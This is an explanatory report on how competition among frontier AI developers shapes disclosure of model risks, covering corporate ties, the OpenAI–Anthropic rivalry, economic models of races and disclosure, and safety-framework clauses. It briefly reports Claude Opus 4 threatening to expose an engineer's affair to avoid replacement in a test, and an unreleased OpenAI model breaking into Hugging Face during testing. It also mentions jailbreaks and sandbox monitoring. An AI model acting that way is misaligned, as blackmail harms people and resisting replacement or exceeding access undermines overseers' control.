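# Competitive incentives and disclosure among frontier AI developers

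## The companies, what they disclose and who receives it

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; xAI, which makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX; Meta; and Amazon. They compete for customers, researchers, capital, computing power and government favour. Their ranking changes quickly. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, attributed the lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and warned that the lead could be brief.

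Each developer knows things about the dangers of its own models that outsiders do not, and it sometimes learns about the dangers of a rival's. Disclosure means sharing this information with the public, a government, investors or another developer. Competition could encourage or discourage disclosure. A company might publish its safety tests to attract cautious customers, or withhold them so that a competitor cannot use them.

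### Rivals that are also partners

Many of these companies are one another's shareholders, suppliers and customers. The clearest example is Amazon, which owns a large part of Anthropic and also trains models that compete with Claude. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The first $8 billion was in convertible notes, a kind of loan that can turn into shares, and the other $10 billion was in non-voting stock. Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% of its shares and Google 13.7% after its stock market listing, according to a later article, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

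Anthropic also pays Amazon for computing. In April 2026 it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. It was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips to train and run Claude. Amazon says engineers from the two companies talk almost daily about the design of future chips. AWS offers Claude to its own customers, more than 100,000 of whom use it, and Amazon's developers also build with Claude. As well as competing with Anthropic, Amazon is its investor, cloud provider, sales channel and customer.

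The investment brings Amazon little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, the shares held mainly by "strategic business partners" carry almost no votes. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Any influence Amazon has is more likely to come from the chips and the sales channel. The marketplaces of all Anthropic's cloud partners together brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

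Reuters obtained a draft prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The company added that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how much computing power they allot to it and how hard they promote its products.

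Google is in a similar position to Amazon's. It holds a stake in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), while also selling its own model, Gemini. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, but Fortune (2026) lists it among Anthropic's backers, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic also rents computing power from xAI, a competitor. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, and the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

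These overlaps give a company mixed reasons for speaking about another's model. A shareholder loses money if the model gets a bad reputation, while a competitor may gain customers. A cloud host whose staff use the model every day may simply notice a fault first. Amazon has warned the US government about an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Observers would guess at different motives for the warning depending on whether they knew Amazon only as a competitor or only as an investor.

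### What a developer knows and whom it tells

Test results are the largest part of the information developers hold about risk. Before a release, staff and outside experts test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether it can deceive the people overseeing it. They also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. After release, the company learns of incidents, such as a criminal using the model for fraud or the model taking an action nobody authorised. The company may also suffer security breaches. The most serious would be the theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

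Internal forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, and how soon, are harder for an outsider to check, though some reach investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. For a government, the same forecast would be a warning about the pace of change.

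The effects of disclosing a jailbreak depend on who receives the information. If the developer announces it publicly, customers can protect themselves, but attackers can copy the method and competitors can cite it in sales pitches. The developer can instead tell a government in confidence. In the United States, the natural recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, which could check whether other companies' models have the same weakness. However, the government could also restrict the model, and it may be a customer the developer hopes to keep.

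Other developers have the most practical use for the warning, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on another, but they are also best placed to profit from it. Economists use the term proprietary cost for the loss a firm suffers when its disclosures help competitors. A description of a jailbreak can reveal how the safeguards work, and a detailed test report can reveal where a company is ahead and by how much. Even so, rivals sometimes consider opening up to each other. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* is about one such arrangement.

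Investors mostly want to know what a danger could cost. A company selling shares to the American public must describe the material risks and can face lawsuits for leaving them out, whereas a private company has more freedom to choose what it tells each investor. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos, OpenAI sent a note to some of its investors saying it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic. Bloomberg soon reported on the note in *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), an example of why companies writing to investors must also consider other readers.

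Wording can also shift with the audience. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, highlighted the fear in Anthropic's draft that AI could end humanity. Mowshowitz thought that in the version filed a month later, Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. That is one reader's judgement of tone, but a simple count of disclosures would miss cases where a company mentions a risk and makes little of it.

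### System cards, safety frameworks and incident reports

Most public disclosure about risk comes in three types of document. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, and California and the European Union now require some of this information by law.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, includes a test in which the model played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. No law required Anthropic to publish this unflattering result. But a system card includes only the tests that the company ran and chose to describe,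 and outsiders can seldom tell whether a missing result was unfavorable, uninteresting or never obtained.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. Outsiders can point to the framework if OpenAI breaks its rules, although OpenAI writes those rules and can change them.

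An incident report is a developer's account of a specific harmful or unauthorised event involving its model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Other companies and potential victims can learn from such a report what to look for. But publishing one also reveals that the developer's safeguards failed, and often only the developer knows whether an incident occurred.

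### How OpenAI and Anthropic became rivals

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the stated aim of building AI for the benefit of all humanity. Dario Amodei, who later became its vice president of research, helped create GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that ChatGPT descends from.

The first serious disagreement between Amodei and Altman seems to date from 2017. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a long article by the journalist Kevin Roose in *The Atlantic*, traces it to a plan code-named "Countries". Musk was drawing back and OpenAI needed money. Its managers first imagined an international alliance that would develop advanced AI together and share the gains. According to five people who knew of the plan, it became one in which states including the United States, China and Russia would put up money and compete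 for early use of the technology. Amodei objected by email that this could sharpen the rivalry between countries. He also asked how OpenAI could still claim to serve everyone once it sold access this way. OpenAI shelved the plan.

In December 2020 Amodei and six colleagues announced at a staff meeting that they were leaving OpenAI. They had already been discussing in a private chat group whom to recruit, where to find money and how many chips they would need. They called the negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce". Before Anthropic existed, the two sides argued over how many employees the group could take, how long each would refrain from poaching the other's staff, what would happen to internal research, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

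Anthropic started work in 2021 under Amodei and his sister Daniela, with a focus on safety and on business customers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Its founders have always given safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI. A *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by To Vima accepts this but also cites quarrels over power and credit. The two explanations can both be true, and ever since, it has been hard to separate principle from an old grievance when either company criticises the other's approach to safety.

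Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (June 2026) reports that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman at once told employees to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. The version of the report in Daily Sabah adds that OpenAI staff were already building a "super-assistant", that the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface, and that OpenAI officials had at one point considered a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back, it later said, to do safety research. It released Claude a few months after ChatGPT.

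The account comes from four unnamed people whom Reuters describes as familiar with the matter, speaking more than three years after the event. Their story is specific and they agree on the outline, which makes it somewhat more credible. But March 2023 was only a date under consideration, and OpenAI already had what it needed to make a chatbot, regardless of what Anthropic did. If the sources are right, fear of a competitor brought the release forward by three or four months. They do not describe any safety test that OpenAI dropped to meet the earlier date.

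OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to react to each other. Reuters' sources say that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after seeing OpenAI's success with them in 2024. When Anthropic's coding tool took off in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between the two companies for something like a race to build ever more powerful models.

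### Why cause is hard to establish

If one developer publishes a long system card and another publishes nothing, the second may be holding back because it fears competitors. The cause could also be a weaker model with fewer dangers to report, a smaller safety team, more cautious lawyers, or managers who think the risks are exaggerated. How much a company discloses therefore does not by itself show how competition affects disclosure.

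OpenAI earns much of its revenue from consumers, while Anthropic has long sold mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions about security before they sign. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its board. Its founders left their previous employer at least partly over safety. If Anthropic publishes an alarming test result, it could be acting on its founders' beliefs or equally on competitive motives, since Amodei has built the company's brand on being safer than OpenAI, and readers can't tell which from the result itself.

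Statistical comparisons do not help much, because there are only about half a dozen leading developers and they all face fierce competition at the same time, which leaves no comparable group without it. Disclosure can also affect competition, since a frank report may win a company customers or cost it a government contract, and so change how strong its rivals are. It is more informative to follow one company through a change in the competition it faces and see what it does differently. The ChatGPT story is an example, but it concerns the timing of a release, and similar evidence about disclosure is much scarcer.

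The available evidence includes economists' models of racing and disclosure, companies' rules about how they may respond to rivals, and outside auditors' scores of what the companies publish. Joint tests, security practices, public statements, reports of particular cases, and financial and lobbying records provide evidence about what the companies did and what they stood to gain.

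## What economic models predict about rivalry and disclosure

Economists have mostly studied rivalry and disclosure with two separate kinds of model. Race models treat what competitors know about each other as fixed and predict how much safety each gives up to finish first. Disclosure models leave out the race and predict whether a firm will publish its private information. Both are useful for identifying the conditions a prediction depends on, and some common claims about AI races hold only under rather narrow conditions. Neither can show what any AI company did or why.

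### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

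Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains about εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss are equal when s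 = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose total safety. Teams are therefore more careful when µ is large, because capability then matters more than cutting safety. They are less careful when there are more teams or enmity is higher.

The same method covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For a race between two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

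| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, the race becomes more dangerous as the teams know more. When both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader takes more precautions the larger its lead, so two evenly matched teams take almost none. When each team knows only its own capability, mainly weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team wins only if its opponent is weak too.

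This pattern partly reverses in the bottom row, where capability matters less and enmity is moderate. A team that knows only its own strength has to allow for a close opponent it cannot see, so even the strongest possible team picks a safety level of about 0.67. If it could see that it led by 0.5 or more, it would choose total safety. The paper's abstract states without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, but the analysis includes this exception.

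The result concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are. A system card usually contains both capability scores and information about how dangerous the system is, and the result is relevant only to the scores.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes one assumption of the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. It models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with the outcome partly a matter of luck. A decisiveness parameter sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and when it is very high the two models agree. In the paper's plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. Under openness, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover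 that they are close cut safety sharply. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety does little to improve the chance of winning, so the first effect is larger.

The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing long-range missiles, but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, and the United States built up its own force quickly. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Disclosure had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik publicly demonstrated a narrow Soviet lead and pushed the United States to hurry its own satellite. The cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and many other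 factors drove the Cold War.

It is uncertain how decisive the race between AI companies is. The lead has changed hands quickly and several developers sell competing models, which suggests that being slightly ahead guarantees little. In this economic model, a less decisive race favours openness. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small lead could grow fast, and openness about capabilities would become riskier.

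Teams in both of these models choose their safety level once, so no team can respond to what another does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, even purely selfish firms slow to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

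Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model, after a fixed delay. In the middle range of risk, firms can now sustain restraint only if the delay is short, because a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can notice and respond, and a longer delay means a larger lead. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Revealing progress does not help when the risk is very low or very high. Where the risk is too low to worry the firms, they race however much they know about each other's progress, and where it is high enough, they can sustain restraint whatever the delay. With any delay at all, both firms racing also remains a possible equilibrium.

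*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the firms have poor information about each other, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

The older result, that knowledge of rivals raises the danger, depends heavily on the assumption that each competitor chooses only once. Openness tempts close competitors to cut corners, but when they compete repeatedly, it also lets each catch the other breaking an understanding. AI companies release new models every few months, so the repeated version describes them better, though the older model would still apply to a company that expected one final, decisive breakthrough.

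Market structure matters as well as what firms know. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. In the model, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though each expects to lose, on average, from reaching AGI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can also delay release. An advantage from being first can make firms release AI too early, but a firm may instead wait to learn from a rival's release at no cost. Waiting for this reason benefits the firm only if the rival's failures become known.

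### A race in the laboratory

Few experiments have studied AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and had them play in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced the company one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. But the risk that a setback would wipe out a player's winnings rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

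In the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than players facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had played safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high. The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. In the fullest analyses, a player's position in the race was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for the opening move.

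The experiment has limited bearing on disclosure because players could see their opponent's choices, accumulated risk and progress throughout. Every player had one opponent, so the experiment did not test how people behave without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had frontier language models play it. The models played more extreme and less varied strategies than people did, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as stand-ins for managers.

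### Unravelling

Race models treat what companies know about their rivals as given, but each company controls much of what its rivals know by deciding what to publish. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) give a reason to expect firms to publish everything, a result economists call unravelling.

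Suppose that the safety of firms' products is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that customers pay each firm according to the safety they expect. If no firm publishes its safety, customers assume the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those firms publish, customers infer that the silent firms are all below 0.5 and assume 0.25 for them, so the firms above 0.25 publish too. This repeats until every firm except the least safe has a reason to publish, and customers assume that any silent firm has a safety of 0.

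The argument holds even for a single seller with no competitors. But it works only if disclosure is free and truthful and customers know that the firm has the information. When a system card omits a test, readers often cannot tell whether the developer ran it, so a developer that withholds a bad result can look the same as one that never ran the test.

### Proprietary cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that disclosure is free. In the model, a firm that publishes incurs a fixed cost, such as the profit it loses by helping competitors. Firms with good enough news still publish and the others stay silent, even though all disclosures are truthful and everyone knows that the silent firms have something to publish.

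A small example shows how it works. Let v be a firm's safety, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let c be the cost of disclosure. A firm that publishes gets v − c. A silent firm gets the average safety of all the silent firms, because customers cannot tell them apart. At some threshold x, a firm does equally well either way:

x − c = E[v given v is at most x] = x/2

x = 2c

If the cost of publishing is c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so the least safe 40% of firms stay silent. Customers value each of them at 0.2, the average safety of that group. A firm with safety 0.3 would net only 0.1 by publishing, so it stays silent. At a cost of 0.3, 60% of firms stay silent, and at 0.5 or more no firm gains by publishing.

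Verrecchia's general result also has the threshold rising with the cost of disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure: A Note* (Richardson, 2001) cites a later finding by Verrecchia that the threshold falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Many tests of dangerous AI capabilities give only rough answers, so on this reasoning developers would disclose less about them than firms with exact measurements would.

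AI companies cite this cost. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted evidence from an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, because of the risk of speeding up other developers. Tougher competition should raise the cost and so make companies disclose less. But it can also make a reputation for safety more valuable, because customers have more alternatives. If customers pay B for each unit of safety instead of 1, the threshold in the example becomes 2c/B. If competition doubles both the cost and the reward, the threshold doesn't change and the same firms publish as before. Theory alone therefore doesn't show whether rivalry makes companies more or less open.

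### When a rival can expose a silent firm

In the example so far, a firm that stays silent keeps its secret. In practice, a competitor may find a weakness and report it, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5. Adding such a rival to the example gives numbers that are illustrative and not a published result.

Let the rival expose each silent firm with probability q. Assume that it exposes safe and unsafe firms equally often and always gets their safety right. Much now depends on whether an exposed firm also suffers the cost c. It might escape, for example if the rival reveals how safe the model is without revealing the technical details that a competitor could use. A silent firm at the threshold then has a probability q of getting its true value x. Otherwise it gets the average of the hidden firms, which is still x/2 because exposure strikes at random:

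x − c = qx + (1 − q)x/2

(1 − q)x/2 = c

x = 2c/(1 − q)

With c = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Now 80% of firms decline to publish and the rival exposes half of them, so 40% of all firms stay hidden, the same share as without a rival. The share is unchanged because it is (1 − q) times 2c/(1 − q), which equals 2c. With c = 0.2, this holds until q reaches 0.6, when no firm volunteers. Fairly safe firms, those between 0.4 and 0.8, stop paying to publish because a rival may do it for them, and half of them now stay hidden. Customers still learn more about the worst products, because only half of the firms below 0.4 stay hidden, down from all of them without a rival.

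If exposure costs the firm c as well, the sum changes:

x − c = q(x − c) + (1 − q)x/2

(1 − q)(x − c) = (1 − q)x/2

x = 2c

If exposure by a rival costs a firm as much as publishing voluntarily, the threshold below which firms stay silent remains 0.4. The rival exposes half of the 40% that are silent, so only 20% stay hidden. Exposure could also cost more than publishing, because customers resent the concealment. If exposure costs k, publishing costs c, and the rival exposes a silent firm with probability q, the threshold is 2(c − qk)/(1 − q). With k at 0.4, twice the cost of publishing, the threshold falls to zero and every firm publishes. The effect of a rival's scrutiny therefore depends less on how often it finds something than on how much worse it is for a firm to be exposed than to publish voluntarily.

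The least realistic assumption is that the rival reports good and bad results alike. A competitor has little reason to advertise how safe another firm's product is, so fairly safe firms could not count on rivals to publicize their results. A competitor might also exaggerate, and customers would then partly discount its claims.

Published models include related penalties. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models firms that investors can sue for hiding unfavourable information. The threat of lawsuits leads firms to volunteer less good news, because investors no longer assume the worst of a silent firm. Stricter law may still improve the flow of information, particularly when the information is proprietary. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), developers who ignore precautions risk being found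 out, in which case customers refuse their product and they earn nothing from it. That penalty is harsh for the AI market, where customers often stay with a product after bad publicity.

### Warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes a race in which a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI model has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning would let defenders repair vulnerable software or tighten access. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning also has reason to think the laboratory has pulled ahead, and may start its own next training run sooner.

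Ding starts from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Mythos, then unreleased, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Public records are not enough to establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can prompt a competitor to act. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

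In the model, a laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most when a rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often than a laboratory with less to lose. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would withhold theirs that most warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. Over a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

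Ding illustrates this with invented numbers. In one case, among laboratories that have found a danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish it. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the overall chance of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points compared with a world in which laboratories cannot warn anyone. When Ding raises the outside reward for publishing, the shares rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points. The size of these effects means little because warnings are rare in the example. The change of sign matters more, since it means that beyond a certain point, larger rewards for publishing warnings make accidents more likely.

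In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. A laboratory that issues a warning even though it expects to fall behind must believe that the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Ding points out that publicity or legal protection can break this guarantee, because the laboratory then gains from issuing the warning. The guarantee also fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the faster race endangers other people. Both exceptions are plausible for AI companies, whose warnings get a lot of press attention.

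The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold in a version of the first case where laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival finding out. Private reports protect people only two-thirds as well as public ones, but the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. Nearly a third of laboratories with evidence of a danger report it, whether or not they are advanced. The calculation assumes that private reports never leak.

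In Verrecchia's model, the firms with the worst results stay silent. In Ding's model, when two laboratories have found the same danger, the more advanced one is less likely to publish it. So when a government sees no warning from a developer, that developer could have a weak safety record, a harmless model or an unusually strong position in the race.

### Evidence from health plans and software

Theory does not settle whether competition increases or reduces disclosure, so evidence from other industries is useful. In *Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (2005), Ginger Zhe Jin studied health maintenance organisations, American insurance plans that also organise their members' medical care. From 1991, these plans could volunteer for quality reviews by the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent non-profit. Jin used data up to 1998 to compare plans that faced more competition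 with plans that faced less.

Plans used disclosure to distinguish themselves from competitors. Yet on average they disclosed less in highly competitive markets, although competition is commonly expected to increase openness. One possible reason is that disclosure distinguishes a plan only while its competitors have not disclosed. Once several plans have good published ratings, another plan gains little by publishing its own and then has to compete with them on price.

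Jin could not assign competition at random, so highly competitive markets may differ in other ways, such as what employers demand from insurers. A review costs money, so thin profits could deter plans from seeking one even if they did not fear helping a rival. Still, the study is one of the few that measure disclosure itself, and it is evidence against the idea that more competition is enough to make companies open.

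The results for software are more encouraging. The same security flaw often appears in several companies' products. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Ashish Arora, Chris Forman and colleagues measured how long each company took to release a patch to repair such a flaw. Companies patched faster when more of their direct competitors shared the flaw, and also when it affected companies in other markets.

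The second group helps identify the cause, because losing customers to a competitor cannot explain why a company reacts to firms outside its market. A likelier explanation is that when any firm releases a patch, attackers and customers learn of the flaw, which leaves slower companies exposed. Arora and other colleagues found more direct support for this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Once a flaw became public, the probability that a company would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

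A jailbreak that works on several companies' models resembles a shared software flaw. If one developer announced it, the others would have reason to fix it quickly. But these studies measure how quickly companies repaired a flaw, not whether they volunteered information about it. A software patch is also easier to observe than a repair to an AI model. The patch has a release date, and outsiders can check whether it fixes the flaw, whereas a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave close variants working.

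### Assumptions that fail for AI

Unravelling depends on claims that customers can check. A health plan's rating came from an independent reviewer, but an AI developer often tests its own unreleased model, chooses the methods and writes the report. A test that finds no danger may also have been too weak to find it. If outsiders cannot tell a careful assessment from a careless one, a developer with a dangerous model can make the same reassuring statement as one with a safe model. Customers then have little reason to reward either, and even a company with good results gains less from publishing them. Testing by CAISI or independent evaluators can make developers' claims partly checkable, provided that the testers get real access and can publish what they find.

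Another assumption is that the people harmed by an unsafe product are the ones paying for it. A business customer cares whether Claude or ChatGPT leaks its data or deletes its files, and may pay more for a safer model. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with an AI model's help may never have used the product. In the worked example, this makes B small for catastrophic risks, so developers would disclose less about them than about everyday faults. The harm to outsiders also encourages racing, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a source of pressure separate from impatience and the contest for the prize.

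Finally, the basic disclosure models assume that one firm's bad news hurts only that firm. But an alarming incident at one AI company may frighten customers away from AI in general, or lead a government to regulate every developer. That risk gives a company another reason not to expose a rival, besides any shares it owns in that rival, and so lowers q, the chance of exposure. A company has more reason to speak up if it expects officials to restrict only the rival's model rather than everyone's.

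## Safety rules that let a company respond to its rivals

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a company change its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards if another developer has a dangerous model and has not protected it properly. Anthropic instead promises to delay its most capable models only if its rivals are also careful or are well behind.

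### OpenAI's clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two danger thresholds, "High" and the more severe "Critical". Critical models need adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguard requirements in the same area, such as cybersecurity. It must first judge that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

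OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In ordinary release decisions, the advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions applies here. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact it, so a rival's conduct could lower the standard for safeguards without any announcement. That standard is also rather vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, objects that OpenAI seldom states how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework falls short of a real commitment.

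The clause is probably still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: OpenAI thought its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Neither reason concerns a competitor. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and linked to the April 2025 announcement. It appears not to have published a replacement by early December.

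OpenAI published further rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers, with a review between stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Before and during staff use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

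The November rules also introduce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries. The headings of the November document deal with OpenAI's own models and incidents, and none mentions competitors. The new reviews therefore seem to leave the 2025 clause in place.

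The clause matters more as safeguards require more resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, now required for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A rival that skipped this monitoring could do more training with the same chips.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

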